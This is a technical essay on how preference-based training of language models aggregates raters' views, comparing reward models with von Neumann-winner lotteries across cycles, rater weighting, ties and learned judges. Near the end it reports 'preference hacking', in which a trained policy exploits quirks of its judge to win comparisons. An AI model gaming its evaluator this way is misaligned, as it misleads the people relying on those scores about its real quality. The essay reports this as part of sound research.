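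When there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only answer in the Smith set, so it gets probability 1. Liu and colleagues proved that, if no majorities are tied, the lottery gives probability 1 to an answer only if it is a Condorcet winner, and otherwise mixes at least three answers. A cycle among some answers does not produce a mixture if there is also a Condorcet winner. In one of their examples, three answers form a cycle but a fourth beats them with 53, 52 and 51 per cent of the vote. The fourth gets probability 1, even though 49 per cent of raters prefer a particular one of the three to it.

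Brandl and colleagues also credit Fishburn with showing that the lottery gives no probability to an answer if there is another answer that every rater prefers to it. Reward models that compute rewards from features of the text can violate this condition. However, the lottery's guarantee holds for the exact solution, and a neural network trained towards that solution may not reach it.

For the 100 raters, the Smith set is A, B and C, so the guarantee that the lottery picks from the Smith set excludes none of them. It would also hold for a lottery that gave B 90 per cent. The proportions come from the requirement that no rival should beat the lottery on average, so a defence of the lottery in a cycle has to rest on that requirement.

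Maura-Rivero and colleagues expect the Smith set to be useful for open-ended prompts, where one text is unlikely to beat every other. Their example is a request to summarise the French Revolution, where the set might be a group of good summaries, each preferred by a majority to any summary outside the group. But the set need not be small or contain only good summaries. If no majority vote is tied, any summary that beats one member of the set must also belong to it, so a few odd majorities can put a poor summary in the set.

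The lottery may still mix only a few alternatives. Brandl and colleagues cite simulations with up to 30 alternatives in which it gave positive probability to fewer than four on average. *Approximately Dominating Sets in Elections* (2025) proves that if a designer accepts a lottery that may lose by a small margin ε, it needs to mix only on the order of 1/ε² answers, however many are available. A model may therefore need only a modest number of answers for each prompt, even if the number of possible texts is enormous.

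The lottery also has a quality guarantee if raters and answers can be represented as points in a space, with each rater preferring whichever answer is nearer. *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (2026) cites a 2024 proof that, under this assumption, the lottery's expected distance from the raters is at most three times that of the best single answer. A Condorcet winner has the same guarantee, and the lottery extends it to cycles. However, a factor of three is a loose bound, and the assumption that distance explains people's preferences is strong.

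### Tests with three colours

Maura-Rivero and colleagues compared the two targets using Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model with about two billion parameters. They asked it to name its favourite colour from red, blue and green. Each training dataset contained 2,048 comparisons. For each comparison, they picked two colours at random, drew one person from a simulated population and recorded which colour that person preferred. They trained one copy of the model as a reward model, a second to maximise the first copy's reward, and a third by the self-play method of Swamy and colleagues.

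The first population was the group of five people described earlier, in which red has the highest Borda score but three of the five like blue best. The copy trained on the reward model almost always answered red, and the self-play copy almost always answered blue. Both results match the theory. The other main population was their even cycle of three people and three colours. The self-play copy gave each colour about a third of the time, whereas the copy trained on the reward model always gave one colour, which happened to be green in the run they report.

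Equal thirds is the correct lottery for that cycle, but two features of the training also favoured an even mixture. The researchers made 10 per cent of each self-play batch a uniform sample of the three colour words, and they strengthened a bonus for varied output so that the model would keep exploring. The model still settled on blue in the majority test, so these measures were not strong enough to force an even mixture regardless of the preferences. But an even cycle is a weak test, because a model that had learned only to vary its answers would also pass it. An uneven cycle, such as the one among the 100 raters, would be more informative.

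Swamy and colleagues did test uneven cycles, though without a language model. They combined three simulated groups in many proportions and calculated the exact lottery for each combination. Self-play learned almost exactly the same lotteries, while training on a reward model typically ended with a single option. Together, the two sets of experiments show that self-play can find the right mixture when there are three options and the preferences are known.

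Open-ended answers are much harder. Three colours make only three pairs, so each pair appeared about 680 times in the data, and Maura-Rivero and colleagues could reward the self-play copy from a table of the shares in the dataset, with no learned judge. Two long answers are almost never identical, so no such table exists for ordinary prompts, and a preference model has to estimate the shares for pairs that nobody has compared. The model being trained also has more to learn. It can mix three colours by adjusting the probability of a single word, but to mix three positions on a disputed question it must spread probability over the many possible wordings of each. Nobody can calculate the exact lottery over all possible essays, so researchers cannot check how close a trained model comes to it.

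Experiments with longer answers have mostly measured how often a judge prefers one model's answers to another's. According to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), one version of NLHF won 59.8 per cent of comparisons against the same model trained by RLHF when both wrote summaries and another language model judged them. Wu and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on 60,000 prompts and raised its length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, a much stronger model at the time, by more than 11 points to 28.5 per cent. These results show that self-play can make a model write answers that a judge prefers, but not whether the model gives the right probabilities to the answers in a cycle.

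### The case that the designer has nothing left to choose

The argument for the von Neumann winner as a target takes the preference matrix as given, so it does not depend on these gaps, which better training might close. A reward model depends on how often each answer appears in the comparisons. Munos and colleagues point out that a preference model essentially does not, because the share of raters who prefer A to B stays the same no matter how often A or B appears. The lottery depends only on those shares, so the designer cannot influence the result by changing how often each answer is compared.

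The designer also doesn't have to decide which majority to overrule or what proportions to use. The lottery must meet one requirement: no rival can beat it on average. This requirement treats all raters alike and all answers alike, and for the 100 raters, exactly one lottery meets it.

Anyone who prefers a different result has to defend one that the raters would vote to replace. If the designer always gave B, 60 of the 100 raters would rather have A. B would beat an equal mixture of the three answers by 53 to 47, even though that mixture may look more neutral. Every other single answer or mixture would also lose to at least one of A, B and C, except the lottery that gives A 4/7, B 1/7 and C 2/7. On average, these raters prefer no alternative to that lottery.

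## Whose answers are counted, and with what weight

The claim that raters on average prefer nothing to the von Neumann winner applies only to the raters the designer asked. Munos and colleagues interpret the preference matrix in terms of a "randomly chosen human", who has to be drawn from some probability distribution over people. They write this distribution as ν, and their mathematics works for any ν. A distribution over a company's paid contractors gives a different matrix from a distribution over all adults, and each matrix has its own von Neumann winner.

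Scalar rewards depend on the same distribution. In their 2026 survey, Halpern and colleagues start both methods from a "target population of annotators". But the same change in that population can affect a lottery and a reward model in opposite ways.

### Four decisions about people

Someone has to decide whose answers to count, which Seth Baum calls the question of standing. This decision has to come first, because a rule for combining views needs a list of people as its input. A vote on who should be on the list would first need its own list of voters. For a question about a drug's side effects, a designer could count answers from doctors, patients or anyone who might ask, and could defend each choice without mentioning which answer it helps.

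The designer must also decide how to sample the eligible people. Volunteers may differ from people who would answer only if paid, and the mix of raters may vary from one pair of answers to the next. Such variation can produce a cycle in the data that the population does not have. Suppose that 55 per cent of the eligible people rank the answers A, B, C and 45 per cent rank them C, B, A. A beats both other answers and should get probability 1. But if the smaller group supplies 55 per cent of the labels on A against C, while both groups label the other two pairs in proportion to their size, then in the data A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 55 to 45. The lottery then gives each answer probability 1/3.

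A designer also has to decide whether to give weight to people or to labels. Training on pooled comparisons estimates the share of labels that favour an answer, so a person who labels 200 comparisons has 20 times the influence of someone who labels ten. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) uses one set of weights for how much each person's welfare counts and a separate distribution for how often each person labels each question. If labels are pooled anonymously, the designer is left with only the labelling distribution.

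Lastly, the designer may give whole groups more or less weight. Pollsters do this, for example, to correct a sample that contains too few older people. A designer might also do it to give a small group some influence over questions where it would otherwise always lose.

### A nearly even split

These decisions matter even when there is no cycle. Suppose 51 per cent of an electorate prefer answer x and 49 per cent prefer answer y. Since x is the Condorcet winner, the lottery gives it probability 1. If a different eligibility rule replaces two x supporters in every 100 voters with y supporters, y gets probability 1 instead.

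Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use a near-tie of this kind to criticise both methods in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*. The rewards for x and y differ by only 0.04, but a policy that only maximises reward always gives the higher-scoring answer, so it switches just as completely. Strong regularisation towards the reference policy would make the change less abrupt in both cases.

With two options, majority rule means a complete switch. That is reasonable if x and y are rival answers to a factual question and the majority is more likely to be right. If the dispute is about taste or values, nearly half the electorate never gets the answer it prefers. Sampling error makes the problem worse, because a random sample of 1,000 raters has a margin of error of about three percentage points and cannot reliably distinguish a 51–49 split from a 49–51 split.

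### Reweighting the 100 raters

Suppose the designer drops the 15 raters who rank the answers B, A, C, perhaps because they live in a country where the model isn't sold. Among the remaining 85, A beats B by 60 to 25, B beats C by 55 to 30, and C beats A by 55 to 30. The lottery becomes 0.294 for A, 0.294 for B and 0.412 for C. Removing 15 of the 40 raters who ranked B first roughly doubles B's probability, from 0.143 to 0.294.

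This follows from the rule for three-answer cycles, which makes B's probability proportional to the margin between the other two answers, C and A. The 15 raters all prefer A to C, so including them cuts C's lead over A from 25 people to 10. When they leave, the lead returns to 25, and the lottery must give more probability to B, which beats C, to offset it.

The designer could also give the same 15 people extra weight:

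| Weight on each of the 15 raters | A | B | C | Reward model's top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.294 | 0.294 | 0.412 | A |
| 1 | 0.571 | 0.143 | 0.286 | B |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | B |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | B |

As the weight on raters who rank B first rises from 0 to 2, B's probability falls to zero. At a weight of 2, A beats both B and C by 60 to 55 and becomes the Condorcet winner. At a weight of 3, B beats A by 70 to 60 and gets all the probability. The reward model changes its top answer only once, from A to B, the direction most people would expect. Each extra rater who ranks B first adds more to B's Borda total than to any other answer's.

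The 15 raters do not clearly gain by leaving, because C, which they rank last, also becomes more likely. By their ranking, a random draw from the old lottery is exactly as likely to be better than a random draw from the new one as it is to be worse.

These 15 people would also have a weight of 2 if each labeled twice as many comparisons as everyone else. Counting people equally gives a mixture of three answers, while counting labels equally always gives A, and both methods are defensible. Deciding whom to count, and with what weight, is therefore a hidden, value-laden choice about whose preferences prevail. The weights also change how the lottery divides probability within a cycle, so requiring that no rival win on average does not settle the proportions until someone has fixed the weights.

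### When the lottery moves smoothly and when it jumps

The main evidence that the lottery is steadier than a reward model is Munos and colleagues' example of three groups whose preferences form a cycle, with each group caring about a different pair of answers. Suppose the group that prefers Y to X grows from 32 to 34 per cent, while the other two shrink from 34 to 33 per cent each. The lottery's probability for Z rises from 0.32 to 0.34 and those for X and Y fall from 0.34 to 0.33, while a policy that maximises reward switches from always giving X to always giving Y.

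This shows an advantage, but no change in the sizes of these groups can reverse a majority, because nobody opposes it. The margins are also large, totalling 100 points, so a shift of one or two points in the population changes each probability by about the same amount.

The lottery is more sensitive to a single rater's judgement when margins are smaller. If 100 raters produce a cycle of three 51–49 majorities, each answer gets a probability of one third. If one rater then reverses one judgement, widening a majority to 52–48, the probability of the answer outside that pair rises to one half.

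A small change in the mix of users can also change the lottery sharply. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the von Neumann winner to the choice between language models instead of answers, and gives an example with English-speaking and Spanish-speaking users. Both groups prefer model 1 to model 2, and model 2 to model 3, by 80 to 20. English speakers also prefer model 1 to model 3 by 80 to 20, but Spanish speakers prefer model 3 to model 1 by the same majority. If 49 per cent of users speak English, the combined preferences form a cycle, and models 1 and 3 each get a probability of just under a half. If 51 per cent speak English, model 1 beats both rivals and gets probability 1.

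So the lottery changes smoothly as long as every majority in a three-answer cycle keeps its direction, though it can change sharply when the margins are small. It jumps when changing the electorate reverses one of the majorities and breaks the cycle. The 100 raters oppose each other on every pair, so giving 15 of them extra weight can produce three quite different results. Munos and colleagues' example cannot show the jump because its groups never oppose each other on the same pair.

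### Who supplies the comparisons

Public data on voters come mostly from leaderboards, which use people's comparisons to rank models. On LMArena, visitors type a prompt, see answers from two randomly selected models and vote for the better one. Khalaf and colleagues analysed 37,109 votes cast between April and July 2025 on prompts in the four most common languages. English prompts accounted for 26,172 votes, Polish for 4,842, Russian for 3,530 and Chinese for 2,565. Votes on Polish prompts had nearly twice the total influence of votes on Chinese ones, although Chinese has many times more speakers. The voters are anonymous and the data include no demographic details, so nobody can reweight the votes to match a population by age, income or country.

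HUMAINE, another leaderboard, does record its voters' age, country, ethnicity and political affiliation. Khalaf and colleagues compared four political groups among these voters. Democrats cast 3,740 votes, Labour supporters 3,594, Republicans 2,998 and independents 2,826. If every vote counts equally, Labour supporters have almost as much influence as Democrats, even though the United States has about five times as many people as Britain. A designer would need different weights depending on whether the aim was to represent users, citizens or political parties.

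Some evidence from LMArena suggests that the weights matter. For each pair of models, Khalaf and colleagues estimated how often two different language groups, drawn in proportion to their votes, would prefer opposite models. For the five most contested pairs, the estimates were between 42 and 47 per cent. But these are the most extreme pairs among 23 models, and some of the counts are small. The most contested pair has 54 comparisons in English, 17 in Polish, 10 in Russian and 5 in Chinese, so chance may explain part of the disagreement.

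Training data have a different weakness, in that very few people judge each pair. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) uses four public datasets that record several judgements of each comparison. Three of them use human raters, averaging 3.5, 4 and about 7.6 per pair, and the fourth uses scores from models instead. Four raters are too few to distinguish a 55 per cent majority from a 70 per cent one on a single pair, so a preference model has to estimate that difference by pooling similar pairs, which different people may have judged. According to the survey by Halpern and colleagues, training must also generalise from these raters to a much broader population of users.

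### Methods that represent or protect groups

Kim and colleagues respond by changing the target. They want each answer's probability to reflect the share of people who rank it first. That share can't be calculated from the preference matrix, but an upper limit can. Anyone who ranks answer A first prefers it to every other answer, so the share who rank A first can't exceed the smallest share who prefer A in any pairwise comparison. The method calculates this limit for each answer and makes the probabilities proportional to the limits.

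For the 100 raters, the limits are 45 per cent for A, 40 for B and 30 for C, which give probabilities of 0.39, 0.35 and 0.26. The actual first-choice shares are 30, 40 and 30 per cent. The method therefore gives A too much, but every answer gets at least 87 per cent of its first-choice share. If the 15 raters who rank B, A, C leave, B's probability falls to 0.29, whereas under the von Neumann winner it doubles. In the 51–49 case, the method gives x 0.51 and y 0.49, and a two-point shift in the electorate moves the result by two points.

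Kim and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee every first-choice group some minimum fraction of its proportional share and also always give a Condorcet winner probability 1. They tested this trade-off on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Against a film chosen at random, the proportional method won 60 per cent of comparisons, the reward-based method 78 per cent and NLHF 77 per cent. But the latter two each gave no probability to at least one film that some people ranked first. On average across runs, the proportional method gave every such film at least 49 per cent of its supporters' proportional share.

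The results with a three-billion-parameter language model were less clear. The experiment compared the new method with direct preference optimisation, a common variant of RLHF that skips the separate reward model. When groups differed over the style of answers, the worst-represented group got 50 per cent of its proportional share under the new method and 38 per cent under the older one. When groups differed over the level of expertise, the figures were 14 and 13 per cent. These measurements were noisy because another language model sorted the answers into groups. An adjustable setting also moves the method from proportionality towards choosing a Condorcet winner, so the designer still decides how much a majority should count.

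Halpern and colleagues assembled their four datasets to test another approach, training several reward models instead of one. They call a set of reward models pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the weighted share of models that prefer the first equals the share of raters who do. A developer can train a separate policy on each reward model and choose among the policies at random, in proportion to the weights. Sets of two to four models matched the raters' shares better than any single reward model with a fixed preference on each pair could, and the gains levelled off at about six models.

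This method needs no group labels, but it reproduces the mix of labellers in the data, including any over-representation of people who label often. The researchers prove that a developer can remove reward models that disagree unusually often with the population while keeping the set roughly calibrated. This could exclude a dangerous view, but the developer chooses the cut-off and so decides which minority views are too extreme to represent.

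Averages can also hide divisions among raters. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, point out that NLHF cannot distinguish an answer that one group loves and another hates from an answer with the same average support that nobody minds. They replace the average with a measure that gives extra weight to bad outcomes. A designer can apply this measure across groups of raters, although their main analysis applies it across competing answers. Wojtowicz and colleagues address the problem more explicitly by maximising total welfare subject to a limit on the harm to any person or group. Their approach needs estimates of each person's or group's preferences, and someone has to choose the welfare weights and the limit.

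The robust lotteries of Khalaf and colleagues stay closest to the von Neumann winner. The designer divides the raters into groups and chooses how far the groups' shares may differ from those in the data. The method then finds the lottery with the best worst-case result across all the permitted shares. This is the ordinary von Neumann winner if no difference is permitted. If the shares may take any values, the lottery is chosen for its result in whichever group fares worst, however small that group is.

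On LMArena, the ordinary lottery put all its probability on one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, whereas the most cautious robust lottery mixed four. On votes set aside for testing, greater caution raised the win rate for the worst-served language groups and slightly lowered it for the best-served ones. The gap between win rates on the training and test votes also shrank from about 6 percentage points to 2, so the cautious lotteries depended less on accidents of the sample. But Khalaf and colleagues grouped voters by language because the data included no other way to group them. Grouping by age or politics could protect different people and produce a different lottery.

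The methods differ most when one group is much larger than another. If 90 per cent of raters prefer x and 10 per cent prefer y, the von Neumann winner always gives x, and Kim and colleagues' method gives x 90 per cent of the time. The most cautious robust lottery, with each camp as a group, gives x half the time, so each supporter of y has nine times as much influence as each supporter of x. The preference matrix is the same in all three cases, and a designer cannot determine from it how much protection the smaller group should have.

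## How ties and indifferent answers are scored

Even after the designer has decided whose comparisons count, some of those people will see no difference between two answers. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined three public sets of leaderboard votes: about 106,000 on text models, 24,000 on search agents and 30,000 on models that read images. Roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the votes in each set were draws.

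The designer can count a tie as half a win for each answer, or discard it. She can also prevent ties by making raters pick one answer, or ask for a graded judgement such as "slightly better". When answers form a cycle, these options can produce different lotteries from the same raters' preferences.

### Half-wins and dropped ties

Suppose that 30 of another 100 raters are indifferent between A and B:

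| Raters | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 25 | B, C, A |
| 30 | C, A, B |
| 15 | A, B, C |
| 30 | A and B equal, then C |

Here 45 raters prefer A to B, 25 prefer B to A and 30 have no preference. If each tie counts as half a win for each answer, A's share is 45 + 15 = 60 per cent. Nobody is indifferent about the other two pairs, in which B beats C by 70 to 30 and C beats A by 55 to 45. The preference matrix is therefore the same as for the original 100 raters, so the lottery is the same too.

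If the designer drops the ties, A has 45 of the remaining 70 votes, and its margin over B grows from 20 to 28.6 points. In a three-answer cycle, a larger margin of A over B raises the probability of C.

| Treatment of the 30 ties | A's share against B, per cent | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half a win each | 60 | 0.571 | 0.143 | 0.286 |
| Dropped | 64.3 | 0.509 | 0.127 | 0.364 |

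The 30 indifferent raters all rank C last, yet dropping their ties makes C more likely.

A designer could defend dropping ties by saying that they are like abstentions, which leave an election to the people who care about it. She could defend counting ties as half-wins by saying that a margin should be small when many people would be content with either answer. The choice between them is hidden because she can defend either option without saying which answer it helps. It is value-laden because it moves probability towards some raters' favourites and away from others'. Its effect is limited, however, because dropping ties never reverses a majority and so cannot change the Condorcet winner or the Smith set.

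The way ties are scored can have a large effect within a cycle. Suppose that 10 raters rank the answers B, C, A and 20 rank them C, A, B. The other 70 see no difference between A and B, but 45 of them rank C below both and 25 rank it above both. If each tie counts as half a win for each answer, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, all by 55 to 45, and each answer gets a probability of 1/3. If ties are dropped, A's margin over B rises from 10 percentage points to 33, and C's probability rises to 5/8.

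Maura-Rivero and colleagues count margins in people, so indifferent people add nothing to them. If the designer divides every margin by the total of 100 raters, dropping ties and counting them as half-wins give the same lottery. The lotteries can differ if she divides each margin by only the number of raters who preferred one option in that pair. Khalaf and colleagues define the number of comparisons between two models as wins plus losses, which excludes ties.

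The smooth shifts in Munos and colleagues' three-group example also depend on counting ties as half-wins. If the designer drops ties instead, everyone who still votes on a pair agrees, so every margin is 100 points and each answer gets 1/3 regardless of the groups' sizes.

The rule for ties can also change which answer a reward model ranks first. If the developer drops the 30 ties and collects replacements, so that every pair again has equally many votes, A's win shares total 1.09 and B's 1.06, and A replaces B as the top answer. If the developer drops the ties without replacing them, the pair A and B carries less weight and B stays first.

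### Why the game needs the half-win

The argument that the von Neumann winner always breaks even relies on a constant-sum game, in which the two players' points always add up to the same total. Maura-Rivero and colleagues note that the usual formula for NLHF has no term for indifference. Write P(y ∼ z) for the share of raters who are indifferent between y and z, and let P(y ≻ z) now count only strict preferences. They give the player who submits y

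P(y ≻ z) + ½ P(y ∼ z)

points. The opponent gets P(z ≻ y) + ½ P(y ∼ z). Since every rater prefers y, prefers z or is indifferent, the two scores add up to 1. The first score also equals

½ + ½ [P(y ≻ z) − P(z ≻ y)],

so a player who maximises it is maximising the margin, which is what the von Neumann winner requires. Halpern and colleagues use the same convention to define Borda scores when raters can be indifferent.

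Without the half-win, the players in the example would share only 70 points out of 100 when A meets B, but 100 when any other pair meets. A player could then lower the opponent's score without raising its own. Suppose that only strict preferences score, and that a coin toss still decides the winner when both players draw the same answer. The lottery with the best guaranteed score is then 5/6 A and 1/6 B, and it guarantees only 45.8 per cent. Self-play would stop changing the model at a different mixture, 40 per cent A, 25 per cent B and 35 per cent C, where all three answers score equally well. With half-wins restored, C beats the first mixture on average, A beats the second, and the two procedures again agree on 4/7 A, 1/7 B and 2/7 C.

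### Forced choices

Training data often record only which answer a rater picked. Maura-Rivero and colleagues show that such data still lead to the von Neumann winner if indifferent raters are equally likely to pick either answer, because each answer then receives half of the ties on average, as the formula requires. If the 30 indifferent raters in the example split evenly, 15 behave as if they ranked A, B, C and 15 as if they ranked B, A, C, so the recorded votes are indistinguishable from those of the original 100 raters.

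People may not guess at random, though. They may favour the answer that they see first:

| What the 30 indifferent raters do | A's share against B, per cent | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split evenly | 60 | 0.571 | 0.143 | 0.286 |
| Pick the first answer, always A | 75 | 0.400 | 0.100 | 0.500 |
| Pick the first answer, always B | 45 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

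Maura-Rivero and colleagues consider their assumption reasonable if the developer randomises the order of the answers. If A appears first in half of its comparisons with B, the bias cancels out. But the balance has to hold for each pair, and a random order often fails to achieve this when few people judge a pair. With four raters, the chance that each answer comes first exactly twice is only three in eight, so alternating the order would be safer.

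Changing the order doesn't remove a bias towards some feature of the answers, such as length. If B is longer and 24 of the 30 indifferent raters pick it for that reason, A's lead over B shrinks to 51–49, and the lottery becomes 0.77 for A, 0.19 for B and 0.04 for C. If more than 25 pick B, B becomes the Condorcet winner. Language models used in place of human raters also have order biases.

Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, add artificial ties to the training data to counter reliance on such features. Their method takes an answer that a rater preferred and changes something that should not affect its quality. It then adds the two versions to the data as a pair, with either one labelled the winner at equal odds. If m is the gap between the rewards that the model implicitly gives the two versions, the average loss on the pair is

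−½ [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)],

which is smallest when m is zero. A pair that the model already scores equally teaches it nothing. Moya and colleagues therefore tried selecting the pairs with the largest gaps, along with a costlier method that estimates each pair's effect on the trained model. Selection reduced the reliance about as much as a random choice of ties did, but with fewer ties. Here, though, the designer declares the tie, not the rater. If some raters really do want shorter answers, training on ties between long and short versions works against them.

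A graded scale would show whether the 30 raters have a slight preference, but the designer must then decide how much a slight preference counts. Suppose all 30 find B slightly better. If each judgement counts as 0.6 of a win for B and 0.4 for A, A leads by 57 to 43 and gets a probability of 0.625. If each counts as a full win for B, B leads by 55 to 45 and gets a probability of 1.

### What a tie can mean

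Leaderboards usually treat a draw as evidence that two models are equally good and move their ratings closer together. Tang and colleagues tested this by leaving draws out of the rating updates and predicting each vote from the ratings at that point. Accuracy rose by 0.5 to 3 per cent, in relative terms, for the four rating systems they tried, even though they still had to predict draws. Leaving out the same number of votes at random made almost no difference.

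They also had GPT-4.1 rate the difficulty and subjectivity of 3,000 prompts. Draws were about 37 per cent more likely on the easiest prompts and 35 per cent more likely on the most objective ones, whereas the closeness of the two models' ratings hardly mattered. These results are a good reason to ignore draws when ranking models across many prompts, but a weaker one when training on answers to a single prompt, because if both answers to an easy question are correct, a half-win for each accurately records the rater's judgment.

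A tie may also mean that both answers are bad. Tang and colleagues code each vote as a win, a loss or a draw, so a tie from a user who likes both answers is recorded the same way as a tie from a user who dislikes both. This difference doesn't affect the margin between the two answers, but it matters to a designer deciding whether the model should give either of them. The lottery's probabilities must add up to 1 even if every available answer is bad.

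Other raters decline to choose because the answers are good in different ways. In *The possibility of parity* (2002), the philosopher Ruth Chang argues that two options can be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good. She calls such options "on a par" and gives the example of choosing between careers in accounting and skydiving. If the two careers were equally good, a slightly higher salary in one would make it the better choice. Many people would still hesitate, which suggests that the careers were not equal to begin with. Other philosophers attribute this hesitation to ignorance, vagueness or incomparability.

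A designer could use the same test on raters who won't choose between A and B. She corrects a small error in A, and everyone prefers the corrected version to the original. Raters who thought the original exactly as good as B now prefer the corrected A to B, so the lottery gives the corrected A probability 1. Raters who thought the two answers on a par may still refuse to choose. If a refusal counts as half a win for each answer, the corrected A ties with B, and the lottery may mix them in any proportion, even giving B every time. Before the correction, both groups would have produced the same 50–50 entry in the matrix.

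Goodman (2021) concludes that AI cannot and should not resolve choices between options on a par. Chang instead wants to change how AI systems handle these choices. Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes her team's work on tools that identify hard choices and bring people into the decision. A model trained towards the von Neumann winner draws an answer at random, and the user gets no sign that the raters found the choice hard.

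### Exact ties between answers

A tie can also arise when raters split exactly 50–50 between two answers. Liu and colleagues and Shi and colleagues both assume this never happens. Under this assumption, Liu and colleagues prove that any set of answers divides into tiers, with each answer beating every answer in the tiers below. Each tier is either a single answer or a cycle, and the top tier is the Smith set. If two answers tie with each other and beat all the rest, they form a top tier that is neither a single answer nor a cycle. The lottery still stays inside the Smith set, because the proof of that doesn't assume there are no ties. But with ties, the lottery can give probability 1 to an answer that is not a Condorcet winner.

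Both papers defend the assumption by saying that an odd number of raters rules out ties and that a more precise comparison can resolve any that remain. But an odd number rules out ties only if every rater judges the pair and has a strict preference. If one of 101 raters is indifferent and the others split evenly, counting the indifferent answer as half a win for each option produces an exact tie.

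Liu and colleagues add that a more precise comparison would leave their theoretical analysis unaffected, but it can still change the lottery substantially. Suppose that five of the original raters who rank the answers B, C, A switch to B, A, C. A and C now tie at 50–50, while A still beats B by 60 to 40 and B still beats C by 70 to 30. No rival beats a lottery that gives A with any probability from 2/3 to 1 and C the rest of the time. If a more precise comparison puts A even slightly ahead of C, A's probability becomes 1, whereas if C is slightly ahead, C's probability is about 1/3.

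Khalaf and colleagues note that the solutions form a convex set, so any mixture of two solutions is also a solution. If there is more than one solution, there are therefore infinitely many. Brandl and colleagues show that multiple solutions occur for only a negligible fraction of all possible preferences, and *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (2021) cites proofs that the solution is unique when an odd number of voters all have strict preferences.

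Ruling out ties does not by itself guarantee a single unbeaten lottery. Suppose that A beats B, B beats C, C beats A, and both A and B beat a fourth answer, D, all by 10 points, while D beats C by 20. No two answers tie, but two quite different lotteries are unbeaten: one with equal parts of A, B and C, and one with 1/2 A, 1/4 C and 1/4 D.

Exact ties are unlikely in a large population but common in small samples. Four raters who choose at random split 2–2 three times in eight. A trained preference model will almost never predict exactly 50 per cent, so its predictions don't show these ties, and its errors then determine which solution the lottery approaches. Swamy and colleagues' complaint about noise in reward models therefore applies here too. Developers can avoid this by pulling the model towards the reference policy (the starting model), which then helps to break the tie.

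## The learned preference model that stands in for the raters

The lotteries for the 100 raters are all calculated from exact shares, such as the 60 per cent who prefer A to B. In practice, people compare almost none of the pairs of answers that come up in training, so a preference model has to predict the shares. Training therefore leads towards the von Neumann winner for the predicted shares, which may differ from the winner for the raters' actual preferences.

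### From labels to predicted shares

Munos and colleagues built their preference model from a language model instructed to act as an expert rater of summaries. It takes a text and two summaries and returns a number between 0 and 1. They trained it on 92,820 human comparisons with the same loss as a reward model, but its prediction for each pair need not come from a difference in rewards. With unlimited labels and a flexible enough network, the prediction would therefore equal the true share of raters who prefer one summary to the other.

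A developer can do without human labels by prompting a language model to act as the only judge, with no further training. She can also drop the judge and have people compare answers as the model being trained writes them. Munos and colleagues note that this avoids the errors of a learned judge, but people must be available throughout training.

The usual test of a judge is its accuracy, meaning how often it predicts a share above half for the answer that a person preferred. On test pairs with high-confidence human labels, the preference model of Munos and colleagues peaked at about 78 per cent, against 76 per cent for a reward model of the same size. Such a gap is weak evidence about cycles. On the judgements of the 100 raters, a perfect preference model would score 61.7 per cent and the best possible ranking 58.3 per cent. Accuracy also does not measure how close the predicted shares are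 to the true ones, so a judge that predicted 51 per cent for the majority's answer on every pair would score as well as one that predicted every share exactly.

### New answers, new prompts and new people

Training moves the policy away from the texts that people labelled, so the judge has to extrapolate to new answers. Training also moves the policy towards whatever the judge scores highly, including answers it scores highly by mistake. Munos and colleagues trained one variant solely to beat the starting model. It won 94 per cent of comparisons with that model but 15 per cent of comparisons with a model trained by RLHF. They suspect "preference hacking", in which a policy exploits quirks of the judge.

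The judge must also infer cycles on new prompts from general patterns, because people may have compared A with B on one question and B with C on another. For example, it might learn from many prompts that raters favour accuracy over clarity, clarity over tact, and tact over accuracy. If raters make these trade-offs differently on medical questions, the judge can predict a cycle that doesn't exist there, or miss a real one.

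The judge also has to stand in for people who never labelled anything, and its input normally doesn't identify the rater. If patients labelled most of the medical comparisons and lawyers most of the legal ones, its predictions for a question about medical law would blend the two groups' preferences in proportions that nobody chose.

### Three designs

The preference model of Munos and colleagues takes both answers as input together. It can in principle represent any preference matrix, but comparing every pair among K answers takes on the order of K² evaluations. The order of the answers also affects the result, because a language model processes text from left to right. In *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note that developers shuffle the order during training, yet the predictions remain "highly asymmetric".

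Zhang and colleagues propose the General Preference Model, which reads each answer once and represents it as a list of numbers. In the simplest version, answer y gets two numbers, y₁ and y₂, and the log odds that a rater prefers y to z are proportional to

y₁z₂ − y₂z₁.

Swapping the two answers reverses the sign of the score, so the two predicted shares always sum to one. If we draw each answer as an arrow from a central point, it beats every answer whose arrow lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from its own, so three evenly spaced arrows form a cycle. If every answer has the same second number, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry. Longer lists contain more such pairs of numbers, and Zhang and colleagues prove that a long enough list can reproduce any pattern of preferences.

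A model that gives each answer two numbers, which can be drawn as an arrow, cannot represent a Condorcet winner that beats three answers in a cycle. For one answer to beat three others, their arrows must all lie within the half turn ahead of its own, and three arrows within half a turn cannot form a cycle. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* proves that longer lists of numbers can represent some cases of this kind, but that for any fixed length there is a cycle too complex to represent alongside such a winner.

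With two numbers per answer, the model also cannot match the 100 raters' majorities exactly. Zhang and colleagues fix the length of every arrow to keep training stable, so the largest log odds in a three-answer cycle must be smaller than the other two combined. Here the log odds for B over C are 0.85, which exceeds the sum of 0.41 for A over B and 0.20 for C over A. The closest possible fit predicts majorities of about 62 per cent for A over B, 68 for B over C and 57 for C over A. This shifts the lottery from 0.57 A, 0.14 B and 0.29 C to 0.49, 0.19 and 0.32. Four numbers per answer would remove the error.

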